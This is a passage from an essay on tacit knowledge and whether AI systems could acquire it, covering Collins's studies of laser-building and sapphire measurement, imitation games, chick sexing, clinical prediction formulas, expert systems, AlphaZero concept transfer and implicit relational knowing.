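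The study doesn't show that a written account could never be enough. Collins himself says that a laboratory might have reinvented the laser without help, and the early articles left things out on purpose. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but an American group working from it still began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

### Grease and patience

In a second case the missing details were much odder. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, studied a measurement that mattered to physicists who were designing mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors. The quality factor, or *Q*, of a crystal expresses how slowly its vibrations die away. If the crystal vibrates at frequency *f*, and the vibration takes a time τ to shrink to about 37% of its starting size, then

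*Q* = π*f*τ

A crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second with a *Q* of 10⁸ has a τ of about 13 minutes. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire. Nobody elsewhere had got above about 5 × 10⁷, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures.

Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high *Q* reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried twenty ways of suspending it without measuring a *Q* above about 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece wasn't as good as he had said. They still trusted him because they had seen how well he worked. During another visit, in June 1999, they measured a *Q* above 10⁸.

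The crystal hangs in a loop of thread, and friction between the two drains energy and lowers the reading. Checkhov used fine silk instead of the Glasgow group's piano wire, and he kept the thread very short. He sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, though the Glasgow group found that only some people had the right kind of skin. He also did his trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. Above all, he kept making tiny adjustments for days after his hosts would have accepted the result.

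Checkhov could have put much of this in a letter. The right amount of grease is harder to convey because there are no words for it. One experimenter judged it by looking at the band it left on the crystal. Collins thinks even the need for patience can be made explicit, and suggests that papers report how many attempts a measurement took. Contact with Moscow may not have been essential either, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the result independently, using tungsten wire.

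Collins and Thorne point out that there will always be some relational knowledge, because scientists keep inventing new techniques before they have finished explaining the old ones. An AI model that had read only the journals would be in roughly the same position as the British laser builders. It would need somebody to tell it about the grease, or a chance to try things for itself, but it would face no deeper obstacle.

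### A bicycle on the Moon

Riders have no time to apply Polanyi's rule for staying upright on a bicycle. Collins thinks this is a fact about our bodies rather than about cycling. He imagines a bicycle on the Moon, where it would topple more slowly, giving the rider more time to apply the rule.

The time a rider has to correct a lean depends on gravity. A rough calculation treats the bicycle and rider as a weight balanced at height *h* above the ground. An uncorrected lean then grows on a timescale of √(*h*/*g*), where *g* is the strength of gravity. With the weight one metre up, a lean of 1° grows to 20° in about 1.2 seconds on Earth and about 2.9 seconds on the Moon. On an asteroid with a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity, it would take about two minutes, which is long enough for the rider to look up the rule and work out how far to turn the handlebars.

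A machine with fast enough sensors and motors can follow the rule without the asteroid's low gravity, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles. So the same rule can be explicit knowledge for an engineer and useless to a child with stabilisers. But cycling is a favourable example because the physics of balance is fairly simple. Nobody has a comparable formula for kneading dough, so Collins's claim that people could make all such knowledge explicit "in principle" is a prediction about future science.

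### Whether anyone has tried to explain it

A sceptic might suspect that "tacit" often just means that nobody has tried very hard to explain the knowledge. Even cycling, the standard example, can be partly explained. A learner who is told that a bicycle stays up as long as it keeps moving can avoid many falls. Experts may not try to explain a skill because they have forgotten what it was like to lack it, or because "you'd have to have been there" is a convenient answer to anyone who questions their judgement. On this view, people should call knowledge tacit only after serious attempts to explain it have failed.

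The laser builders' experience supports the sceptic, since one sentence about short wires would have saved some of them a lot of trouble. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial that retold the sapphire dispute, called the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". But the learner in the sceptic's own example still has to practise, so trying harder to explain somatic knowledge may produce a better machine or a better teacher without removing the need for practice. Collins doubts that trying harder would fully explain collective knowledge.

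### Cycling in traffic

Collins's example of collective knowledge is riding the same bicycle through a city. The cyclist has to judge whether a driver will give way, what a glance means, and how small a gap is acceptable. A manoeuvre that is normal in one city may be rude or dangerous in another, and the conventions change as the traffic does. A visitor with faster reactions would still have to learn the local conventions. It is also possible to succeed at something without doing it correctly. Collins notes that a martial artist could win a bout by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but that would not be a right move, and other people decide which moves are right.

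His argument that machines will lack this kind of knowledge goes roughly as follows:

1. In many activities, a society decides what counts as acting correctly, and its standards vary with the situation and change over time.
2. Nobody can write these standards down completely, as far as we can foresee.
3. So anyone who wants to learn them, and keep up with them, has to be socialised, meaning that they have to take part in the society.
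4. Machines are not socialised.
5. So machines lack collective tacit knowledge.

Premise 1 is plainly true of traffic and manners, but it matters less in some fields. Collins and Thorne accept that machines can contribute to research in fields where specialists agree almost completely on procedure, such as molecular biology.

Collins defended something like premise 2 in *The TEA Set*, with the letter *x* in algebra as his example. The letter usually means the same thing in chalk as in ink, and on any day of the week, but a capital *X* sometimes means something different. Anyone who tries to list all such rules ends up with something like a list of every past use of the letter, which doesn't determine what the next use will mean. This is a good reason to doubt that a complete rulebook is possible, but it doesn't show that a learner needs one, since pupils learn algebra without one.

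Premise 3 is weaker because it leaves out other ways of learning. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary traffic in several cities. They have no social life, and learned partly from recorded examples of how people drive. But they rely on engineers to notice when conditions change and to update the taxis, much as a breadmaker relies on the people around it. So the premise is more convincing about keeping up with a society's standards than about first learning them.

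### Fluent talk without the practice

Collins's later work raises a harder question for premise 3, which is how much a learner needs to take part. From the mid-1990s he spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, and eventually he was arguing with them about technical matters although he could not do their work. He called this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's language without the ability to practise it. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, contrast it with contributory expertise, which practitioners have. They offer the bold conjecture that someone with only interactional expertise could in principle do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone.

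The idea grew out of a dispute with Dreyfus, who held that computers could not be intelligent because they lacked bodies. One of Dreyfus's critics cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had been almost totally disabled from birth but, by Sacks's account, spoke with complete fluency. Collins agreed that an individual doesn't need a typical body to learn a society's language. He imagined a lion cub that could converse and grew up among people. It would learn to talk about chairs as they do, although its knees bend the wrong way for sitting on one. But the society as a whole needs people who sit on chairs, because otherwise its talk about chairs would stop reflecting how they are used.

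Collins and Robert Evans tested the conjecture with the imitation game, a three-player test like the one Alan Turing proposed for machines. A judge who belongs to some group types questions to two people in other rooms, one who also belongs and answers honestly, and one who only pretends to belong. The judge typically asks six to eight questions before deciding which is which. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), judges could not tell a group's full members from pretenders who were well socialised in its language, but they could spot pretenders who were not well socialised in it. Colour-blind people, for example, have heard others talk about colour all their lives, and they easily pass as people who see it.

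Running the game in the other direction as well provides a control. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes how Collins and Evans had sighted people pretend to be blind, with blind judges, and blind people pretend to be sighted, with sighted judges. The blind participants were better at pretending, presumably because they live surrounded by sighted people's talk, while most sighted people rarely hear blind people talk.

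Collins, a sociologist, took the test himself. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven questions, and nine other physicists in the field read both sets of answers. *Nature* reported in 2006 that seven of them couldn't tell which answers were Collins's and that the other two thought he was the physicist.

These results are suggestive, but a handful of typed answers can't show that someone fully understands a field. Arsal and colleagues point out that some judges may ask harder questions than others, and that Collins and Evans let people play several roles and then treated the results as independent. In Arsal and colleagues' version of the test, blind and sighted people described how they would cross a street, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group. Separate judges then assessed the descriptions one at a time. The judges included sighted specialists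 who work with blind people and sighted people who rarely met any. Arsal and colleagues concluded that people can pick up the relevant tacit knowledge by spending time with those who have it.

If the conjecture is right, an AI without a body could learn to discuss baking as well as a baker and to judge other people's plans for a bakery. It still couldn't bake, on Collins and Evans's account, because conversation can teach someone to understand a practice but not to do it.

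### Whether training counts as socialisation

In 1996 Collins was confident that computers could not be socialised, but language models make this much less obvious. They learn from an enormous amount of what a society has written. If a person can come to understand a practice through its language alone, it seems reasonable to count training on a society's language as a form of socialisation. Models have also learned to pass as human in ordinary conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran three-player imitation games with five-minute text conversations, and GPT-4.5, when told to adopt a particular persona, passed as the human 73% of the time.

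Collins and Thorne answer that models have access to the wrong language. New knowledge starts as talk within small groups of experts, and only some of it reaches print. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper by a physics professor that attacked their kind of detector. They decided not to pursue it, though they knew they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein. Their reasons included that they had never heard of the journal or the author, and that the paper's line of attack was long out of date. He argues that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to one another. A model could look up some of these things, such as the author's record, but deciding how much they should count is harder.

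Collins and Thorne also gave 20 models a new version of the Monty Hall problem in April 2025. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping for a car, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch, because the car is in the remaining box two times out of three. In the new version, the players have survived an apocalypse. All 20 models still advised switching. The researchers also collected 14 answers from people and excluded four, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the original solution. The other ten all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, in which case it is better to stick with the first box.

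The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The people had just had the original puzzle and its solution explained to them, which invited them to look for what had changed. The models are also old by now, but later success on this puzzle is uninformative. Collins and Thorne expected newer models to get the answer right within a year or two, but said this would only be because people had discussed the puzzle or developers had put the answer in by hand.

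Unsolved problems are a better test of their broader claim that models fail when a question is missing from the written record. In July 2026 the AI model Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, as Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) recount in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. No text contained the answer, so the broad claim is wrong. The result is weaker evidence about collective knowledge, because a brief calculation can confirm the counterexample regardless of mathematicians' current habits and tastes, while no calculation can show that a cyclist has been rude.

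Other critics doubt that reading about a practice could ever amount to taking part in it. Thalmann (2026) argues in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?* that a system that keeps learning from selected data is still not a participant who answers to the standards of a practice. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues reject the idea that large models are agents and compare them to writing and print, which give people access to what others have learned.

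A defender of the models can reply that people do correct them by rating their answers, and that developers use the ratings in training. A model presumably doesn't mind disapproval as an apprentice does, which may be a reason to deny that it has knowledge. But critics would have to show that getting things right requires minding disapproval before they could conclude that a model couldn't behave correctly. A more practical difficulty is that a model trained on last year's text will miss this year's changes until somebody supplies new material.

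Collins and Thorne don't rule out a machine that is socialised more thoroughly. They imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their conversation, but think it would also need the general apprenticeship in physics that the physicists had before they specialised. Collins himself falls short of that standard. He says that after 45 years in their company he still lacks something they use to judge which papers to ignore.

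## Turning expert judgement into rules and formulas

The sceptic about tacit knowledge wanted people to try seriously to explain a skill before calling it inexpressible. Psychologists and computer scientists have made many such attempts since the 1950s. Some took very little effort and worked surprisingly well, while others took decades and mostly didn't.

### Sexing chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks as early as possible, because males eat and never lay. The visible difference between day-old males and females is in the bead, a pinhead-sized bump inside the vent under the tail. A professional chick sexer squeezes the vent open, looks for about half a second and drops the chick into one of two trays. Good sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Yet *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they often say they have no idea how they decide.

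Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the experts see. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area on 18 published pictures. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the male's bead is convex and the female's is flat or concave. They sketched this difference for Carlson, and he agreed.

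They then asked 36 students and academics with no experience of chicks to sort the same pictures. Half of these novices then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and described a male's as like a ball or a watermelon and a female's as flattish or like an upside-down pine tree. This group's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%, while that of the novices who got no sheet fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for 24 years on average, scored 72%.

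The test was an imperfect comparison of a minute's reading with 24 years of practice. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types. If each type had appeared as often as it does in real flocks, the professionals would have scored about 84% and the instructed novices about 90%. The professionals had also never worked from pictures, and with a live chick they can press on a doubtful bead and watch it change shape. Biederman and Shiffrar say their novices would have lacked the manual skill to do the job. The test may also have overstated the rule's accuracy, since the researchers found the rule by studying the same 18 pictures.

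The instruction sheet probably gave novices much of what the professionals were using, and the pattern of mistakes is better evidence of this. Before the instruction, the pictures that novices got wrong were only weakly related to the ones that professionals got wrong (a correlation of 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82.

None of the professionals recalled seeing such a diagram in training. They had learned by sexing live chicks while an expert checked their work. In Collins's terms, then, the rule about the bead was relational tacit knowledge, and the grip that opens the vent is somatic. The professionals said they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy but more than three years to reach their best. They spent much of those years learning very rare types, in which the simple difference is hard to see.

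### Judges against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician or a formula predicts better when both have the same facts about a patient, such as test scores and a case history. The clinician thinks the facts over, and the formula combines them mechanically. This comparison tests experts' judgement without requiring them to explain it. Meehl found about 20 such comparisons, and the formula won almost all of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) sets out the same contrast.

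The later evidence is less one-sided but still favours mechanical prediction. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better than clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies. Clinicians did substantially better in only a few, and in the rest the two were about equally accurate.

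Most of these formulas come from records of how earlier cases turned out, so their success doesn't show that anyone has captured what clinicians know. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, came closer to testing that, because he built his formulas out of the clinicians' own judgements. He had data from 29 clinical psychologists, each of whom had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. All the patients had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis (a milder kind of disorder). The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a standard personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the 11 weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings:

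rating ≈ *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₁*x*₁₁

Here the *x*'s are the patient's scores and the *w*'s are the weights. The calculation did not use the correct diagnoses, but for 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula matched those diagnoses better than the psychologist did. The formulas did about as well when Goldberg built them from half the patients and tested them on the other half.

A formula that copies an expert's judgement can outperform the expert, and an invented example shows how. Suppose a psychologist has two scores for each patient, A and B, and thinks A matters twice as much as B, so she usually rates patients by 2A + B. But she gets tired and distracted, and rates two patients 2 points too low and two others 2 points too high.

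| Patient | A | B | Her rating | Formula | True severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A statistician needs only A, B and her ratings to find her weights. Her ratings average 8 for patients with a high A and 4 for those with a low A. The rating rises by 4 when A rises by 2, so the weight on A is 2. The same calculation for B gives a weight of 1. Her lapses cancel out, so the formula recovers her policy exactly.

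She rated patient 2 above patient 1, who has the same A and a higher B. The formula puts them in the right order. Its correlation with true severity is 0.95, compared with 0.71 for her own ratings. It isn't perfect, because it reflects her mistaken belief that A matters more than B.

Real psychologists gain much less than this. In Goldberg's data the average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their formulas. He used an equation that separates what a formula removes from what it keeps:

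*r*(formula) = *G R*ₑ

*r*(judge) = *G R*ₑ*R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₑ is how well the best possible weights predict the diagnosis, and *G* is how closely the judge's formula agrees with that best formula. *R*ₛ is how well the judge's formula predicts the judge's own ratings. *C* reflects any correct insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores mean something different together than they do separately. With Goldberg's averages, the correlation between the judge's formula and the diagnosis is 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. Multiplying that by an *R*ₛ of 0.77 gives 0.24, and the judge's extra insight adds back about 0.05. So the psychologists did know something that their formulas missed, but it raised their accuracy by less than their inconsistency lowered it.

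*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives a good reason to doubt that Goldberg had extracted each psychologist's hidden policy. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tried formulas with random weights, making sure only that each score counted in the right direction. On Goldberg's patients these averaged 0.30, almost the same as the psychologists' formulas. Giving every score equal weight did better still, at 0.34. The exact weights an expert used therefore hardly mattered, and the useful part was knowing which things to look at and in which direction each should count.

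Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing and coding information and bad at combining it. One of his examples is a study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Doctors recorded several features of each patient's biopsy and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients would live, but a formula using the features that the same doctors had recorded did. The formula could replace the doctors' overall rating, but someone who could read a biopsy still had to record the features.

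### When an expert's hunch is worth having

Clinical psychologists may have been an easy target. Daniel Kahneman made his name by documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein by studying fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. They expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together but found that they mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), say that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions:

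- The environment is regular enough to offer valid cues about what is going on or what will happen next.
- The person has had an adequate chance to learn those cues, through practice and good feedback.

Chess meets both conditions, and so does much of firefighting and nursing. Picking stocks doesn't, because a stock's price should already reflect any public information that could help predict its future price. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. His predictions were usually right because he checked by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, which spread the infection.

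Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus among researchers that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under conditions that can be specified. Kahneman and Klein point out that the expert's confidence is not one of them. These conditions apply to particular tasks, not to whole professions. A 1992 review by James Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges and test pilots and poor performance among stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, and it placed nurses and doctors in both groups.

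This matters for stating tacit knowledge because some experts who can't explain their judgements have no real skill to explain. Where the skill is real, Kahneman and Klein think it must rest on cues that somebody could specify, at least in principle. They cite nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but couldn't say how. In a study published in 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter took nurses back through particular incidents in detail and drew up a list of cues. Some of the cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a course for new nurses.

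This is a real success, although Kahneman and Klein report only that the course spread widely, not how well its students did. Stating every cue may also be possible only "in principle". In Kahneman and Klein's example, a child recognises dogs from valid cues without being able to state them. Adults can't state them much better, and a complete list might be far too long for anyone to write or use.

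### Expert systems and Cyc

In the 1970s and 1980s many AI researchers tried to write such lists anyway. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert and turned the answers into if-then rules, and a program called an expert system chained the rules together to reach a conclusion. One of the best known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University. It used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In a typical rule, if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the infection had probably entered through the gut, the program concluded with moderate confidence that a certain kind of bacterium was involved.

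MYCIN worked well within its speciality. In a blind test published in 1979, eight outside specialists judged prescriptions for ten cases of meningitis. They rated 65% of MYCIN's as acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five infectious-disease experts at Stanford. Hospitals never adopted it, partly because doctors had to type in so much information.

Getting rules out of experts was slow, and Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the field, called it the bottleneck. He described experts who would agree to a rule and then add that, once you had seen enough patients, you realised it wasn't really true. Dreyfus took such stories as confirmation that experts don't use rules. A less dramatic explanation is that people have poor access to the causes of their own judgements. If so, experts may give an interviewer a rule they were taught years ago or have just made up. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter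 avoided this problem by asking nurses about particular babies rather than about nursing in general.

The rules also needed constant upkeep. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to check that customers' orders included all the right parts and to work out how they fitted together. XCON saved the company a lot of money, but by 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and engineers had to alter roughly half of them every year because the products kept changing.

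Expert systems could also fail badly just outside their speciality. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, pointed out that MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration long before the treatment ended. MYCIN had no rule about dehydration because no specialist would think to mention it to a colleague.

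Douglas Lenat thought the remedy was to write down common sense as well. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter into a computer the millions of things that people know but encyclopedias leave out, such as that you can't be in two places at once. His staff wrote these in a formal language so that the program could draw conclusions from them. An early version processed a text about a man named Fred who was shaving with an electric razor. Its entries included the fact that people have no electrical parts, so it output a question about whether Fred was still a person while he shaved.

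Many ordinary truths also turned out to hold only in some contexts. For example, vampires don't exist, but in fiction Dracula is a vampire. Lenat's team dealt with this by dividing Cyc into thousands of "microtheories", each internally consistent. But somebody or something then has to choose the right microtheory for the situation, which is the old problem of knowing which rule applies.

By 2017 Cyc held more than 24 million rules and assertions, after well over 1,000 person-years of work. Companies and government agencies found uses for parts of it, but it never reached the stage Lenat had hoped for in the 1980s, when it would contain enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading. After more than three decades, it is hard to believe that Cyc just needed more rules, especially as language models now handle questions like the one about Fred without anyone having written the rules down.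 Still, nobody can prove that more rules wouldn't have worked.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

What machines learn from practice, like expert judgement, is hard to put into rules. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any human, but what it has learned is spread over millions of parameters that no one can read as chess advice. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of this knowledge and teach it to grandmasters.

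When AlphaZero considers a position, its network produces a long list of intermediate numbers, *z*. The researchers compared positions from lines of play that AlphaZero preferred (*z*⁺) with positions from worse lines that it had considered (*z*⁻). They then looked for a direction *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Each such direction is a candidate concept, something the better line has more of. The researchers kept a candidate only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. For each surviving concept, they chose positions that showed it strongly and used them as puzzles.

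Four grandmasters took part, all of them current or former world champions. They tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. According to *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), an earlier version of the work, each saw between 36 and 48 puzzles, and their scores rose as follows:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
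| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, which is encouraging, but the numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, in which case the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle. The study also had no control group, so it is hard to tell whether they learned the concepts or just got used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary.

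The grandmasters studied example positions and AlphaZero's moves, without a verbal explanation of any concept. The direction *v* is a precise description, but it would be no more use to a chess player than Polanyi's formula is to a cyclist. If the training worked, the grandmasters gained tacit knowledge without having it stated to them, much as Tanaka did when she learned to knead.

### What demanding reasons can cost

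Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argues that pressing people to state their reasons can make their judgements worse. He compares human thinking to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo searches through possible sequences of moves, which anyone can follow, but it relies on a neural network's estimates of which positions are promising. The network learned these estimates from a huge number of games, and nobody can lay them out as an argument. Kulveit thinks human experts are similar, and that the mind often reaches a conclusion by one process and justifies it by another.

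If that is right, demanding reasons encourages people to invent arguments for what they already believe. If somebody then refutes the invented argument, the expert may give up a sound judgement that never depended on it. Demanding reasons can also keep experts from using judgements they can't explain. A Go master who played only the moves he could justify to a beginner would be a much weaker player. Kulveit suggests that experts should instead say what their intuition is based on, for example that they have played at national level, so that others can decide how far to trust it.

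That works for Go because a player's record is public and hard to fake. Kulveit also applies his argument to disputes about the risks of advanced AI, where nobody has a record of predictions that came true over many similar cases. Kahneman and Klein would say that intuition deserves little trust there, and people may have only arguments that others can check. Goldberg's psychologists had plenty of experience and presumably trusted their impressions, but most of them would have done better to follow a crude formula. So Kulveit's argument is strongest in fields with plentiful feedback, where a good judge can leave some judgements unexplained because the results will show whether they are sound.

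### Where rules go far enough

In the successful formulas, as Dawes explains, each cue shifts the prediction in the same direction whatever the other cues are. A higher exam mark makes an applicant look better whether or not the references are good, so a simple sum can't be far wrong. In Dreyfus's horse race, by contrast, a fact like the jockey's quarrel matters only in combination with other facts, and each combination may need its own rule. The same is true of the rare types of chick, where a feature that reveals the sex in one type may mean nothing in another.

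Stability also matters. The rule about the bead doesn't have to be revised every year, as XCON did. It also helps if people can check the answer, because otherwise they can't tell a real cue from a professional superstition. When chick sexers disagreed, they could check a chick's sex by cutting it open.

How much of a skill a rule must capture to be useful depends partly on how accurate the work has to be. One hatchery in the 1960s paid chick sexers 1 cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right about 97% of the time to break even. One who was right 95% of the time would owe the hatchery 80 cents for every hundred chicks. A rule that covers the common types may therefore help a beginner a great deal without making them accurate enough to be hired.

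Even the best of these rules relied on abilities that nobody had stated. Biederman and Shiffrar's sheet worked because its readers could already tell a round shape from a pointed one in a photograph at a glance. A computer in 1987 could not have used the same instructions to sex chicks, because it lacked that ability.

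## Knowing how to deal with particular people

A general rule about chicks suits a chick sexer, who never sees the same chick twice. But teachers, nurses and therapists see the same people repeatedly, and what calms one frightened patient may annoy the next. Their knowledge can therefore seem impossible to capture in a general description.

### A toddler and her mother

The psychologist Karlen Lyons-Ruth named this sort of know-how in *Implicit Relational Knowing* (1998). She belonged to the Boston Change Process Study Group, whose psychoanalysts and infant researchers began meeting in 1995. They doubted that therapy works only by explaining patients' feelings to them, partly because patients tended to remember moments of real connection with the therapist rather than the explanations.

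Implicit relational knowing means knowing how to do things with other people, such as joke with them, show affection or get their attention. Lyons-Ruth compares it to knowing how to ride a bicycle, except that it also involves feelings and another person's responses. Children have it long before they can talk. Adults go on using it mostly without noticing, though they haven't repressed it in the way Freud thought people repress painful wishes.

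Lyons-Ruth's main example is an 18-month-old girl she calls Tracy, whose mother had been receiving therapeutic home visits for nine months. In a laboratory playroom, the mother twice went out and came back. The first time, Tracy said "Mommy!" and took a few steps towards her, but her mother asked what she was doing and didn't bend down to hug her. Tracy walked past her and tried to push the door open. The second absence upset Tracy badly, and a research assistant couldn't calm her. When the mother returned, she gave Tracy two short, awkward hugs and steered her back to the toys. Tracy soon slid off her lap and held out her arms. Her mother held out hers, and neither moved for a long moment. Then Tracy gave a little laugh and sank into her mother's arms, and her mother rocked her, murmuring "I know". Lyons-Ruth thinks such a moment changes what each expects of the other, without either putting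 it into words.

Implicit relational knowing is different from Collins's relational tacit knowledge, despite the similar name. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but haven't, such as a patient's deafness in one ear when a nurse forgets to mention it to the next shift. Her feel for how long to let him sit in silence is implicit relational knowing.

### What a new nurse lacks

Imagine a nurse who has looked after a patient, Mr Ellis, for three weeks. She is generally good with frightened people, speaking slowly and telling them what she is about to do. She also knows Mr Ellis, who makes jokes when he is scared and goes quiet when he is in pain. They have a relationship, too. He trusts her because she stayed late on the night of his operation, and she would feel bad if she let him down.

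If she goes on holiday, an equally experienced replacement with the same general skill can learn some things about Mr Ellis from his notes and more by spending time with him. But nobody can hand over the relationship, so the replacement will have to start a new one.

An argument that abstractions can't capture what the nurse has with Mr Ellis might go as follows:

1. An abstraction leaves out particulars so that it covers many cases.
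2. Dealing well with a particular person depends on particulars about them and about what has passed between the two of you.
3. People can't put all of those particulars into words.
4. A relationship also requires that each person has a stake in it, and no description can supply that.
5. So no abstraction can capture either a person's knowledge of somebody or their relationship with them.

Premise 1 is true by definition, but it only rules out *general* descriptions. "Mr Ellis jokes when he is scared" is an explicit description of one man. A general rule can also tell a nurse how to find out what she needs to know. *The Two-Person Unconscious* (Lyons-Ruth, 1999) describes empathy as the result of skilled guessing and checking, rather than a direct grasp of what another person feels. A parent with a crying baby offers the bear, then the blanket, then wonders about new teeth. Any parent could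 follow that procedure, although the answer will differ for each baby.

Premise 2 is more plausible for some kinds of work than for others. A nurse can take blood from a stranger, but a psychotherapist who treated every patient as a stranger each week would probably make little progress.

For premise 3, Lyons-Ruth says that turning this knowledge into words is laborious and "never completely accomplished". Babies' behaviour is good evidence that people can have the knowledge without words, but weaker evidence that an observer couldn't supply the words, since Lyons-Ruth herself describes in considerable detail how Tracy approaches her mother. Even if every description leaves something out, the missing part may not matter much. Lyons-Ruth also says that nobody fully knows another person's mind, so mothers and nurses don't have complete knowledge either.

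Premise 4 seems right, and Tracy's case supports it. The research assistant presumably knew how to comfort toddlers, and the mother had just misread her daughter several times, yet only the mother could comfort Tracy. But the assistant may have lacked a relationship with Tracy rather than knowledge. A biographer may know more about a man than his brother does without having the brother's relationship with him. If a relationship isn't a kind of knowledge, an intelligence could have all practical knowledge and still be unable to do some of what Tracy's mother did.

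Knowledge of how to deal with a particular person can't be fully stated, or derived from knowledge of people in general. However much an AI knew about people in general, it would still have to get to know each new patient. This doesn't show that it couldn't, because people get to know each other without complete descriptions, and a machine might too. A single system could get to know millions of patients, which no nurse could, provided that it remembered them and they were willing to talk to it.

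### What a model learned from maths tutors

General skill with people is the easiest part to test, because researchers can use strangers. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to extract this skill from maths tutors. They gave a language model examples of what the tutors did, whereas the builders of expert systems had asked experts to explain themselves.

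They used a collection of online tutoring conversations with American children in first to fifth grade. Each conversation ends with a child's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's actual reply and the reply an expert said they would have given. For instance, a child said that Mike, who had 4 cookies and ate 3, had 10 left. The novice called it a good try and awarded a point. The expert also praised the attempt, but suggested drawing the 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike ate.

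The researchers who assembled the collection had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into three steps: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and decide what the strategy is for. Cho and colleagues used these steps to represent the best that experts could do in words. They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to extract the experts' thinking from 320 of the conversations. It produced eight steps, including one to begin by acknowledging the child's effort.

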